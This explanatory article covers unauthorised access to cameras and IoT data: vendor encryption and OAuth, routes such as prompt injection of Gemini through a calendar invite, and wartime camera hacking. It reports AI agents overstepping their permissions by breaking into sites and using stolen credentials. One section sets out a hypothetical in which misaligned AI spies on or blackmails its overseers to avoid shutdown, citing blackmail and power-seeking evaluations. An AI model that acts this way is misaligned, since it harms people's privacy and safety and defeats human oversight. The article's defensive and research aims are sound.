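# Unauthorised access by AI systems to surveillance networks and Internet-of-Things data: what access controls are meant to prevent

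## How cameras, sensors and AI systems are connected, and what makes access unauthorised

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices with sensors or motors that send data or receive commands over a network. Examples include doorbells, cameras, thermostats, door locks, robot vacuum cleaners and licence-plate readers. A surveillance network is a set of cameras, microphones or plate readers whose recordings someone can view or search from one place. It can range from three home cameras linked to a phone app to a city's cameras viewed from a control room.

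For most of the history of these devices a person had to watch the recordings. Language models can now write a sentence about each clip, answer typed questions about past footage and, in some products, operate the devices as well. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions with software tools. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* sets agents apart from chatbots by what people hand them: a goal, and then tools such as a web browser, the means to run code, or credentials. (A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission.)

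Access is unauthorised when a person or program reaches a device or recording without permission from someone entitled to give it, or when the permission does not cover the action, time or purpose. A correct password therefore does not by itself make access authorised. For example, a stronger password would not stop an assistant from signing in properly and then opening the front door because of an instruction in a stranger's message.

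### One picture, from a doorbell to an AI assistant

One example is a doorbell camera that takes a picture of a visitor. *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), published by Amazon's camera company Ring, explains in detail who holds the encryption keys to such a picture, and Google's pages for its Nest cameras cover the last step. Both companies are describing their own products.

The camera compresses the video it records. Newer Ring models also encrypt the video themselves, with a key that changes every five minutes. The camera holds its own key material, and the owner uses the app to choose which phones and browsers get keys that can decrypt the video. Older Ring cameras cannot do this encryption, so Ring applies it when the video reaches its servers.

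The home router comes next, and its credential is the Wi-Fi password, which the household sets to control who may join the home network. The password doesn't give anyone the right to watch the video, but devices that join with it can reach one another. Experts in Khaleej Times' *UAE home security cameras* (2026) warn that an intruder who controls a camera can use it to attack other devices on the same Wi-Fi.

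The router sends the picture to the vendor cloud, the manufacturer's servers through which a device and its owner's app usually communicate. A setting that many owners have never looked at determines who can open the picture there. Ring's older default encrypted video on its way to the cloud and in storage, but Ring's own services could still read it. Mozilla's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* says this protected video from outsiders but not from Ring, and that the setup process does not mention the distinction.

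According to Ring, a new default began reaching customers in phases in September 2026. Ring now receives a copy of the keys, keeps it for 24 hours in a secure enclave, a sealed-off computing environment that no Ring employee can log into, and then deletes it. The enclave software releases a key only to a service that runs a feature active on the customer's account, such as video search. When the owner later plays an old clip or searches old footage, the app supplies the key again for that one job. Ring says its cloud cannot add itself to the group of devices that hold a camera's keys; only the owner's apps and browsers can add or remove it.

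The enclave protects the keys, but the service that runs the feature decrypts the picture outside the enclave. Ring acknowledges this gap in its paper and lists moving those services into enclaves as work it is still exploring. So while an AI feature is processing the visitor's face, the owner relies on Ring's internal access rules and monitoring.

The remaining setting is end-to-end encryption, under which only the owner's devices ever hold the keys. It closes that gap by removing the AI features that run on Ring's servers. Consumer Reports lists person detection, facial recognition and AI video search among the losses, and doubts that the trade is worth it for everyone. (It also lists round-the-clock recording, as does Mozilla. Ring's August 2026 paper says that this keeps working.)

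The app on the owner's phone needs both a login for the account and separate keys for the video. Ring used to require only the login. Under the new design, a thief who has only the password can get into the account but cannot play the recordings. To spare customers extra steps, Ring lets an iPhone with Apple's cloud keychain switched on fetch the keys in the background after an ordinary sign-in, so the safety of those customers' recordings depends partly on their Apple account. The owner can also give another person access to just one camera, and that person cannot view anything recorded before the invitation.

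The last step is the AI assistant, which footage can reach in two ways. In the first, the vendor runs the assistant itself. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, its Gemini model describes recorded events, sends an evening summary of the day, and answers searches such as "When did the dog walker come by?" Only adult administrators of the home can use these features, and they choose which cameras to include. Google's servers already receive the recordings, so the owner turns the features on in the app without sharing a new password. The assistant behind the search box may also be able to control the home. Google's *Learn more about Ask Home* lists real-time control of devices and, for paying subscribers, the creation of automations.

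An outside company's assistant needs a credential of its own, and Google issues one through OAuth, a common standard for lending limited access without giving away a password. It works like this:

1. The outside developer sends the owner to a Google page, where the owner logs in.
2. The owner picks the homes, devices and kinds of access to grant, and consents.
3. The developer receives a code and exchanges it for an access token, a short-lived digital pass.
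4. Every later request to the camera must carry that token.

Each time a developer uses its token to make a request, Google's servers check that the owner manages the device, that the owner agreed to let this developer read or change the function requested, and that Google has approved the developer for it. The owner can also revoke access, which means withdrawing a permission or credential so that it stops working at once. Google says its tokens expire immediately when an owner does this.

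### Networks searched from one console

The parts of a city or company network are similar to those in a home system, but the people involved have different roles. The organisation owns the cameras. An administrator creates accounts and decides which cameras each account can reach, and an operator signs in at a console and may have access to hundreds of cameras through one login. The people being filmed have no credentials and cannot turn the cameras off. At home, the person who grants access is usually affected by that decision, though visitors and neighbours have no say there either.

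A stolen operator login may expose everyone who crossed a town centre that month, far more people than a stolen household login would. An AI search tool increases the exposure, because the hours a person needed to go through the footage used to limit how much anyone could learn from it. If the tool runs with the operator's permissions, it can reach every camera the operator can. These tools may also do more than search. *When Surveillance Becomes Intelligence and Risk Becomes Invisible* (Plante, 2026) describes video surveillance moving from passive monitoring into autonomous decision-making.

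Permission can also depend on purpose. A homeowner can look at the doorbell footage out of curiosity, but an operator has access only to do a job. A search unrelated to that job is unauthorised, even though the console will run it.

### Checking who is asking, and checking what they may do

Authentication is checking who or what is asking for access, and authorisation is checking whether that person or program may take the requested action on a particular device or record.

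Ring explains its new encryption with the example of a handyman who borrows the house key only for as long as the job takes. The same example shows the difference between authentication and authorisation. Checking his identity card at the door is authentication, while letting him into the kitchen to mend the sink, but not into the bedroom, is authorisation. If he is who his card says he is but goes through the bedroom drawers, the identity check has worked and his access to the bedroom is still unauthorised.

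Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it, such as a key to one room for one afternoon. Taking that access back is called revocation, and people forget to do it. Khaleej Times reported that a family had a man install their cameras in 2023 and found, eight or nine months later, that he could still watch them. He admitted that he had looked at footage and said he had kept the access in case something broke. The family had never given him their login details, and they still do not know how he had set it up. They might have found out sooner with an audit log, which records who or what accessed which device or data, when, and for what stated purpose.

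These distinctions are harder to apply when access is given to software that plans its steps as it goes. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat identification, authentication, authorisation and logging as separate problems for AI agents. They also ask how an agent should prove that it acts on behalf of a particular person. A camera service that receives only the owner's login cannot distinguish the owner's requests from those of the owner's agent.

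### Four routes to unauthorised access

In a **break-in**, an intruder with no permission uses AI to get past the checks or to find a place that has none. This now takes less skill. A hobbyist who used an AI coding assistant to study his own DJI robot vacuum found that he could reach other people's. Attackers are also automating the work. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a tool that directs hijacked AI models to find targets and steal credentials with no human approving the steps, though the article reports no theft of video. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that people who use AI to improve their hacking are the biggest current threat, ahead of AI systems that go wrong on their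 own. He also says that home camera security has historically been very weak.

An outsider without permission to access a device can gain access by misleading an AI assistant that has it. In this method, called prompt injection, the outsider plants text or other content where the assistant will read it, so that the assistant follows it as an instruction. Researchers did this to Google's Gemini with a calendar invitation, and the assistant operated devices in the home.

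**Overreaching agent.** Without any outside interference, the agent goes beyond its permission because doing so helps with its task. Live Science reports that an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government statistics site after it was blocked. Other OpenAI agents used exposed credentials, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Neither account concerns cameras, but if an owner asks an agent to find out who took a parcel, the agent could similarly log in to a neighbour's camera that still has its factory password.

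An operator with a valid login can misuse an AI system by using it for a purpose their permission doesn't cover. For example, a security guard who is allowed to search the company's cameras for stolen equipment might type in a request for every clip of one colleague from the past month.

| Route | What the login check finds | Control aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | A stolen or guessed credential, or no check at all | Strong authentication, security updates, and a permission check on the server for every device |
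| Misled assistant | The owner's own assistant, properly signed in | Keeping content the assistant reads apart from instructions; asking the owner before sensitive actions |
| Overreaching agent | A valid credential, either issued to the agent or found by it | Narrow, short-lived permissions enforced outside the model; monitoring and quick revocation |
| Misuse by an operator | A real employee at a real console | A stated purpose for each search, and an audit log that somebody else reviews |

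The middle column shows why a control that works well against one route can be useless against another. A code sent to the owner's phone at sign-in stops a stranger who has guessed the password, but it doesn't stop planted instructions, because the assistant signed in long before it read them. Google's three checks on outside apps would not stop the attacker's request either, because the owner does manage the camera and did consent, and Google did approve the developer. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) makes the same point about agents generally, since they can work with legitimate credentials and improvise.

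Logs work well against a prying guard, who can be identified and fired. But when an intruder uses a stolen login, the log records the owner's name, and the video has already been taken by the time anyone reads the entry. End-to-end encryption keeps the recordings from anyone who breaks into the vendor's servers. It also means no AI search runs on those servers, so an attacker can't manipulate one. But it doesn't protect against someone holding the owner's unlocked phone.

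Least privilege is the closest thing to a control that helps everywhere, because it limits the damage however a problem starts. An assistant that can view one doorbell camera and cannot unlock anything is less useful to an attacker and can do less harm by itself. The rule is harder to apply at a security console, where a guard may need every camera in the building, and to agents that are useful because they find steps nobody listed in advance. Booth and colleagues ask the industry, as an open question, how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need. Their project would begin with agents inside companies, where the organisation can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves agents that belong to individuals, including most that would use a doorbell camera, to possible later work.

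## Deciding which harms the controls must prevent

Narrowing a permission sensibly requires knowing what harm the wider permission would do, and a camera's owner may not know. The Wall Street Journal, in an October 2026 account of camera hacking in war, describes a poultry farmer in northern Israel who opened his phone app to check on his chickens and found that the language had changed to Arabic. Hackers had taken control of the camera because, from outside the coop, it also showed Israeli forces moving near the Lebanese border.

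For that reason it makes more sense to sort the harms by what an intruder gains than by what the device is for.

### What an intruder can gain

A single live feed is enough to watch someone, and deleting recordings sooner doesn't help, because the watcher need not keep anything. The installer who could still see a family's cameras months after fitting them had this kind of access. The thought of being watched can also do harm by itself. Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, wrote on its website in 2025 that Israelis with a message for it should find the nearest traffic camera and talk. An AI assistant could combine a single feed with much more data. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes assistants that combine data from connected devices, phones, cars, homes and social media, and so help malicious people identify, target or coerce someone.

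A burglar may not need video to learn when a building is empty. Motion alerts, a thermostat set to "away" and the time someone last locked the door all suggest that nobody is there. Encrypting the video doesn't prevent this harm if the alerts and device settings stay readable. An AI search tool also reduces the work involved. An owner might use it to check when the dog walker came by, but anyone signed in to the account could use it to find out which afternoons the house is usually quiet.

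Tracking someone's movements depends on combining views from many cameras. Each view may show only what a passer-by could have seen, but together they show where the person lives, works and stops on the way. Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, says Iranian operatives hacked road and car-park cameras to follow prominent people, according to Al Bayan's *ثغرات الكاميرات المدنية تهدد الأمن القومي العالمي*. Licence-plate readers make tracking easiest, since a plate is short text that a computer can search for. Recognising faces is harder, and in some places the law restricts it. Permission to search all the cameras is therefore very different from permission to view one, even if the same login gives both.

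An intruder who can operate a device can open a lock, turn a camera to the wall or switch off the heating, and withdrawing his access afterwards won't undo the change. In the Gemini calendar attack, planted text was enough to activate devices in a home. Some intruders want only to use the computer inside the device. Help Net Security reports that the security company Symantec captured a script that searched for go2rtc, a program that streams video in smart camera gateways, and hid cryptocurrency-mining software in the program's folders. A log of who viewed which clip would probably contain no trace of such an intrusion.

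Military targeting can draw on all of these. An army wants to know where people and vehicles are, when they move, and what its strikes have hit.

### Camera hacking in war

In 2024 Russian hackers took over residential webcams in Kyiv, including one that a condominium association had installed to monitor the neighbourhood. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, told the Journal that Russia meant to use the video to find targets and to correct the aim of later missiles. Team OneFist, an international hacker group that supports Ukraine, watched hacked camera feeds from the Kerch Strait Bridge to Crimea and saw that Russia had put motion detectors under the bridge to stop attacks from the water.

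Iran has used the same method against Israel. During the June 2025 war, a former deputy head of Israel's cyber directorate said on public radio that Iranians were connecting to home cameras to see where missiles had landed, and he told people to turn their cameras off or change the passwords (Hindustan Times, *Iranian hackers hijacking home security cameras to spy within Israel*). In the same conflict, someone allegedly compromised a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before a missile hit the institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Surge in Attacks on Surveillance Cameras Linked to Iranian Hackers*.

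The best-known case is also the hardest to check. The Journal states that hacking Iranian traffic cameras helped Israel gather intelligence for the killing of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026. Bug's Croatian article *Od Irana do Ukrajine svi pokušavaju hakirati sigurnosne kamere* relays a Financial Times report that the Israeli military had accessed almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras. According to RecentlyHeard's *How Hacked Surveillance Cameras Are Fueling Assassinations In Iran*, the Associated Press cited two unnamed people as its source for the cameras' role.

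At least one Russian intelligence service systematically spies through internet-connected cameras in Ukraine and in countries outside the fighting, namely the Netherlands and other EU and NATO countries, according to AIVD's *Russian state actors are compromising IP cameras* (2026), an advisory from the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services. The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks* reports that the services identified two purposes, following NATO's military supplies and finding Ukrainian troops to target. A shop camera that overlooks a railway yard, for example, could be used to follow supplies.

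The numbers in these accounts measure different things, and few of them count cameras that someone actually broke into.

| Figure | Who gives it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.2 billion | S-RM, a cybersecurity consultancy | An estimate of all internet-connected cameras worldwide, hacked or not |
| More than 250 | Israel's National Cyber Directorate | Sensitive Israeli cameras that Iran-linked groups broke into in 2026 |
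| Tens of thousands | Israel's National Cyber Directorate | Israeli cameras with weaknesses Iranian hackers could use |
| About 40,000 | The SBU | Cameras it found to be a possible risk and then secured, redirected or blocked, since 2022 |
| Hundreds | Check Point, an Israeli security company | Attempts on cameras in Israel that it says it blocked |

The Israeli figure of 250 covers only break-ins that the directorate considers an immediate danger to national security. The directorate says the full number since the start of the Iran war is far higher. Check Point could see only networks that use its own firewalls, as Bug points out, so its results over-represent Israel, where it has more customers. The two government counts come from countries at war, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

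The claim that AI has made camera hacking easier has weaker support than any of these counts. The Journal states the claim itself and quotes Kristopher Kortright, the leader of Team OneFist, as saying "AI changed everything." He takes part in such attacks, so he may well know, but the article gives no figures for break-ins with and without AI. The directorate says Iran-linked groups breached more sensitive cameras in 2026 than in earlier years, but a war also began that year, which would have raised the number anyway.

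Check Point's findings suggest that the break-ins did not require AI. The hackers tried five known flaws in cameras made by Hikvision and Dahua. Sergey Shykevich, who leads threat research at Check Point, told Bug or its source that none was complicated, and the makers had already issued fixes for all five. One had been public since 2017. Default passwords, which the Israeli directorate mentions, take even less skill to exploit. AI is more likely to have changed what happens after the break-in, when somebody has to look at the footage.

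### What it takes to watch a thousand cameras

A thousand cameras running all day record 24,000 hours of video. If each person watches one camera for an eight-hour shift, covering them all takes 3,000 people a day. If each guard watches ten screens at once, 300 are enough, but they will miss more.

Software can sample the video instead. Taking one frame every ten seconds produces 8,640 images a day from each camera, or 8.64 million from a thousand cameras. An AI model can describe each image or compare it with a photograph.

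The cost depends on the provider's price per image, which varies with the model and image size. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent, the day's images cost $8,640, or $8.64 per camera. At a hundredth of a cent, they cost $864. Paying the 3,000 watchers an assumed wage of $15 an hour would cost $360,000. The software is cheaper as long as each image costs less than about four cents.

The person carrying out the surveillance may not be the one paying for the computing. In the attacks that Symantec recorded, the operators used other people's AI models without permission and the models' owners paid, so high prices would not discourage such operators.

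Sampling leaves gaps at each camera, but a large network makes up for them. A person who crosses a camera's view in five seconds appears in a sampled frame only about half the time. If the timing at each camera is independent, someone who passes five such cameras has roughly a 97% chance of appearing at least once.

The number of errors also grows with the number of images. If the software wrongly reports a match in one image out of every thousand, it raises 8,640 false alarms a day. Checking each for a minute takes 144 hours, or 18 people on eight-hour shifts, which is still a small fraction of 3,000. An intruder who skips the checking needs almost no staff, but someone who looks like the target can then be mistaken for them and, in a war, could be killed.

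Camera operators need to review permissions granted years ago for human viewing before anyone connects AI to the cameras.

### Could an AI system spy on the people who oversee it?

So far a person has directed the spying. Some researchers worry that a misaligned AI system could itself use surveillance against the people who can correct it or switch it off. A misaligned system is one that pursues a goal contrary to what its developers or users want.

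The argument has two parts, each from a different work. The essay *GPT 2030 and catastrophic drives* covers surveillance. It describes a hypothetical future model with superhuman hacking skills and human-level planning. A user tells the model to collect all the information it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Gathering information becomes a drive that overrides its safety training. The model breaks into other computers to run more copies of itself, and into surveillance cameras and messaging servers to gather more information. It then infers that people will try to shut it down, and the cameras help it react to their plans faster than they can make them.

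Another harm is the use of personal information to pressure people. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider a misaligned system working inside the company that built it. The system finds compromising information about an employee and uses blackmail to get more privileges, or to make the employee copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a computer outside the company. In their example, the information comes from what the employee has confided or from public material online. A hacked home camera would be another source, though their example doesn't include one.

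Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. An AI system comes to pursue a goal its developers and users did not intend.
2. Knowing what its overseers plan, or having a hold over one of them, would help it reach that goal, and it acts on this.
3. It gets into cameras, messages or personal records without permission.
4. It picks out the few facts that matter, such as who is about to switch it off or who has a secret.
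5. It uses those facts to move first, or to threaten someone into helping it, and its overseers fail to stop it in time.

The first two steps concern what a system is inclined to do, and they are the most disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that for control to be lost, a system able to undermine human control must also tend to use that ability against people's intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats it as plausible but not certain that some imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts gaining unauthorised sources of information and resisting monitoring as forms of power-seeking, but it also gives reasons to doubt that systems will seek power. A system planning how to send all the electricity to one town may never consider seeking power, and training will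 presumably select strongly against power-seeking that people can see.

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested this tendency directly in *SysAdmin*. They put seven frontier models in charge of a Linux computer inside a sealed test environment and gave them routine tasks, 2,800 in all. An innocent method was good enough for each task, but a power-seeking one offered some advantage. For instance, a model asked to create an account that could only read log files might also give itself full control of the machine. Some runs included a warning that the model would face termination if it failed too many tests. Scanning the network and collecting unnecessary data both counted as power-seeking, so the experiment covered behaviour close to spying.

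After correcting for errors by the AI judges, Azarm and colleagues estimated power-seeking at between 0 and about 5% for each model. When they told models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the low estimates aren't due to judges missing obvious cases. This is good evidence that the models rarely seek power unprompted in ordinary computer administration. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do with a camera network, and even a small tendency has many chances to appear when an agent handles thousands of tasks. The models also showed other faults more strongly, including resistance to having their goals changed, which is closer to a motive for watching their overseers.

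AI systems have already taken the third step, getting access. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, 2026). An agent may not need to break in. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Meta's consumer agent Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had never knowingly let it see. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters reproduced the access with help from Signal and a research institute. Meta called the examples isolated and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant.

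Muse seems to have been trying to help when it read the message. But it had private information about a woman's family because of a setting she had not noticed, and a system with bad motives could have obtained that information the same way.

Picking out the useful facts would be easier for this purpose than for an army. Ten cameras near the right homes and offices produce 86,400 images a day at the sampling rate above, a hundredth of the earlier total. However, systems engineers consulted for the essay expected the model to run about a thousand times less efficiently on a network of hijacked consumer computers than on specialised machines. That matters much less for an AI system already at work on its company's servers than for one with thousands of copies to run.

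The experimental evidence on blackmail has changed since the argument first appeared. According to the description Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to made-up emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Dassanayake and colleagues report that the model attempted blackmail in 84% of the simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports rates of up to 96% for Opus 4 on a blackmail evaluation, and no blackmail by any Claude model since Haiku 4.5. So training can remove this behaviour from a test, at least when Anthropic tests its own models.

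That doesn't show that the danger has gone. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found four other failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Even for Opus 4, the original test supports only part of the surveillance argument, because the experimenters gave the model the secret. The test concerns what a model does with leverage it already has, not whether it would hack a camera or search for someone's weakness to gain that leverage.

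The least tested step is whether the overseers would fail to stop the system. Blackmail exposes the blackmailer if the victim reports it, and a company can give several people a say in whether to grant more access. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought that existing models probably could not sustain a manipulation campaign in the real world. The essay puts the chance that something like each of its four scenarios is possible at between 3% and 20%, assuming a system as capable as the imagined one exists. It ranks the camera scenario third of the four for plausibility and expresses doubt that it would clearly end in human defeat.

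A sceptic can fairly answer that no known incident shows an AI system seeking surveillance for its own purposes. Agents have gone after data they were not supposed to have. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* reports that one Claude agent got past a paywall to reach voter counts in Georgia, but it did so for the statistics project it was working on. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* (2026) says that none of the incidents it covers involved a model deciding by itself to attack random targets. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the Hugging Face break-in negligence. In the same article, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did what their training had rewarded.

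The usual reply is that the lack of known incidents proves little. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can fully observe a loss of control only after it has happened, when regaining control may be impossible. A system that spied on its overseers would also have reason to hide it. This answers the claim that the danger cannot exist, but it is not evidence that the danger does exist, and a theory that explained away every year without incidents could not be tested. The same paper acknowledges that existing studies have not settled which combinations of warning signs would show that a system is approaching loss of control. Experiments such as SysAdmin therefore matter more than the lack of incidents, and they currently suggest a low but uncertain risk.

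An organisation can act on a risk of that size without settling the dispute, because the first precautions take little effort. It can keep office cameras, staff messages and personnel files on accounts that its AI agents cannot reach, and have more than one person decide what an agent can access. Keeping the accounts separate also protects staff from an agent that has no hidden goal but reads their messages because that makes a task easier.

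## Securing the devices and the company servers behind them

Keeping office cameras on accounts that AI agents cannot reach works only if the cameras, and the vendor's servers behind them, turn away anyone who lacks the right account. The work of securing them goes in this order:

1. List every connected device and everyone who can sign in to it.
2. Replace the default passwords.
3. Install the security updates.
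4. Take the devices off the open internet.
5. Separate them from the other machines on the local network.
6. Test whether one customer's credential opens another customer's device.

Owners can do all of this themselves except the final test, which covers the manufacturer's servers and needs the manufacturer's cooperation. If the manufacturer skips that test, owners cannot make up for it by securing their own devices.

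### Listing devices, changing passwords and installing updates

The inventory comes first because people don't update cameras they have forgotten. For each device, it should list the model, the software version, the accounts that can access it, the outside servers it contacts, and what it can monitor or control. The entry for the Israeli poultry farmer's camera would have needed a note that it also had a view of the border.

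A scan from outside can find devices that the owner missed, but Russian intelligence can run the same scan. In July 2026 the internet-scanning company Censys found over a million cameras in Europe that anyone could reach over the internet, according to iPress' *У Європі виявили 87 000 вразливих IP-камер, якими може скористатись розвідка рф* (2026). At least 87,000 of them, about one in twelve, had a known security flaw. More may be vulnerable, because an outside scan cannot detect weak or stolen passwords.

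In 2016 the Mirai malware broke into cameras and home routers by trying just over 60 factory usernames and passwords. Its operators then used the devices to knock large websites offline. An infected camera kept working almost normally, so its owner had little reason to suspect anything. Restarting it removed the infection, but unless the owner changed the password at once, Mirai infected it again within minutes.

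Guessing passwords still worked ten years later. Between 17 June and 22 July 2026, someone broke into 14,530 devices made by the Chinese manufacturer Dahua, in a campaign that the security company Hunt.io named Operation CameraSwarm. According to SC Media's *Operation CameraSwarm compromises over 14,500 Dahua devices*, the attacker got into 12,324 of them (85%) by attacking passwords, 1,923 through two flaws in Dahua's login check, and 283 through Dahua's own remote-viewing service.

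Hunt.io found the campaign by accident because the attacker had left a working folder unprotected on a web server. The folder held logs, credentials and pictures from the cameras, according to Xakep's *Хакеры взломали 14 500 камер Dahua всего за 35 дней* (2026).

The same folder shows why changing the password may not be enough. The attacker's software created an extra account on the cameras with the flawed login check. Hunt.io's researchers warn that on most versions of the firmware (the software built into the camera), this account can survive a password change and even a factory reset. The attacker also had a program that worked out password-recovery codes from a camera's serial number. An owner who suspects a break-in therefore has to check for unrecognised accounts and replace the camera if one can't be removed.

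Dahua fixed the two login flaws years ago. In May 2022, Estonia's Information System Authority counted almost 1,500 Dahua devices easily visible from the internet, and about 13% of them still had at least one known flaw, according to Postimees' *Eestis on paarsada väljapressimistele avatud Hiina tootja valvekaamerat lappimata turvaaukudega*. The Estonian authorities warned the owners and knew of no abuse at the time. The article highlights the two flaws that the CameraSwarm operator used four years later.

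Cameras by other makers have the same problem. Between 2 September and 1 October 2026, attackers used a ready-made scanning template to try to exploit a five-year-old flaw in Hikvision cameras and recorders in Ukraine, according to Cybernews' *Hackers revive old Hikvision camera trick in spy campaign*. GreyNoise, the company that spotted the attempts, doesn't know whether any succeeded.

Owners should turn on automatic updates where the maker offers them. A camera that no longer gets updates needs replacing unless nothing outside its own network can reach it.

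### Taking devices off the internet and away from other machines

Many cameras can be reached from the open internet even though their owners never chose to expose them. A feature called Universal Plug and Play lets a camera open a path through the router from outside without a password. iPress reports that specialists advise turning this feature off on cameras, along with any unused network services.

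A firewall that blocks direct connections to a camera doesn't necessarily block connections through the vendor's own service. Dahua's Easy4IP service, for example, can connect a phone to a camera behind such a firewall by using the camera's serial number. In October 2026 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, warned that intruders were using the service to get into Dahua cameras and recorders. The intruders had watched video, changed settings and created accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine Using P2P Access* (2026).

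The serial numbers were easy to guess because part of each number is the same for every unit in a product family, and the rest is a counter that goes up almost one by one. Attackers could try large quantities of numbers without the service slowing them down or locking them out. CERT-UA therefore considers every device with the service switched on to be at risk.

An intruder who finds a camera in this way still needs a weak password or an unpatched flaw to get into it, so the earlier steps matter even for a camera that seems hidden. But according to the CameraSwarm operator's own statistics, the service required only a serial number to set up a connection to the device in 89.4% of cases.

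CERT-UA advises owners to switch the service off if they don't need it. Those who want to watch from elsewhere can use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into their own network, as the Estonian authority recommended in 2022. The VPN's login then needs the same care as the camera's did, because it gives access to the network.

Keeping devices on a separate network limits what an intruder can reach after a break-in. Offices usually do this with a VLAN, a section of the network that the switches and router keep apart from the rest. The rules might let the cameras send video to the recorder and let the guards' computers open the recorder, and block everything else. An intruder who controls a camera then cannot reach the payroll computer, and malware on a laptop cannot reach the cameras. In a home, a guest Wi-Fi network can give similar protection if the router keeps it apart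 from the main one, though some features may stop working when the phone and the camera are on different networks.

Someone should test the rules by trying to open a camera's login page from an ordinary office computer. The attempt should fail.

Unique passwords, up-to-date software and separate networks don't protect the data a device sends to its manufacturer. A vacuum cleaner with all three still sends messages to the manufacturer's cloud servers, and anyone who can read them there doesn't need access to the home network.

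### The DJI Romo case

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicates with the company's servers. He then took his vacuum's private token, which the servers used to verify that he was entitled to its data, and used it to connect his own program to them.

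The servers gave Azdoufal data from about 7,000 vacuums. The Verge broke the story, and its full report appears in Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. The reporter watched Azdoufal's laptop list 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries within nine minutes and collect more than 100,000 of their messages. Each robot sent a message every three seconds with details such as its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning and the obstacles it had met. Including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, he had access to more than 10,000 devices.

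To check that the robots were real, the reporter asked a colleague, who was reviewing a Romo, for the robot's serial number. With the 14-digit number, Azdoufal could see that the robot was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Within minutes the reporter was looking at an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home, which was in another country. The robots' internet addresses also gave their rough locations.

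The evidence on cameras and microphones is less direct. Azdoufal says he could look and listen through other people's robots, and that he tested this with a friend. DJI had restricted that access by the time of the demonstration, so the reporter saw him open only his own camera, without the PIN meant to protect it. DJI accepts that the flaw created a "theoretical potential" for strangers to watch live video. Popular Science and other outlets that report access to thousands of live cameras are describing what the token made possible, and nobody has shown that Azdoufal watched thousands of homes.

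DJI says it found the flaw in late January during an internal review, and that two independent researchers reported it afterwards. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. The company installed a fix on 8 February, but not on every part of its service. On 10 February a spokesperson told The Verge that the problem was solved, about half an hour before Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of robots still responding to his program. DJI completed another update that day, and by the next morning the program could reach no robots, including his own. Customers did not have to do anything, because a company can fix a flaw on its servers for everybody at once. A flaw in a camera's own software can stay open for years while owners put off the update.

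DJI first told The Verge that nearly all the activity it had found involving the flaw came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". In a later post, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI left out the exceptions and said it had found no evidence of misuse. Outsiders cannot check either statement.

Two problems remained after the February updates. One was the missing PIN check, and the other was so serious that The Verge agreed not to describe it. DroneXL (2026) reported that DJI promised a fix within weeks. In March, DJI told The Verge that it had dealt with the PIN problem, according to a copy of the article at Techyes. DJI also agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries but didn't tell him which one.

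### Why encryption in transit did not help

DJI said its vacuums had always used TLS, the encryption that protects web pages, and nobody has shown otherwise. TLS protects a message between the vacuum and the server, which decrypts it and then encrypts it again for each recipient. This stops an eavesdropper on the Wi-Fi from reading the message, but if the server wrongly lists another customer as a recipient, that customer gets a readable copy.

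The Romo used MQTT, a common system for passing messages between connected devices. Each device sends its messages to a central server under a label, and an app can request messages under particular labels or all of them at once. DJI's server checked that Azdoufal's token was genuine, but not which labels it allowed him to read. He told The Verge that TLS encryption "only protects the pipe", and DroneXL gives the same explanation.

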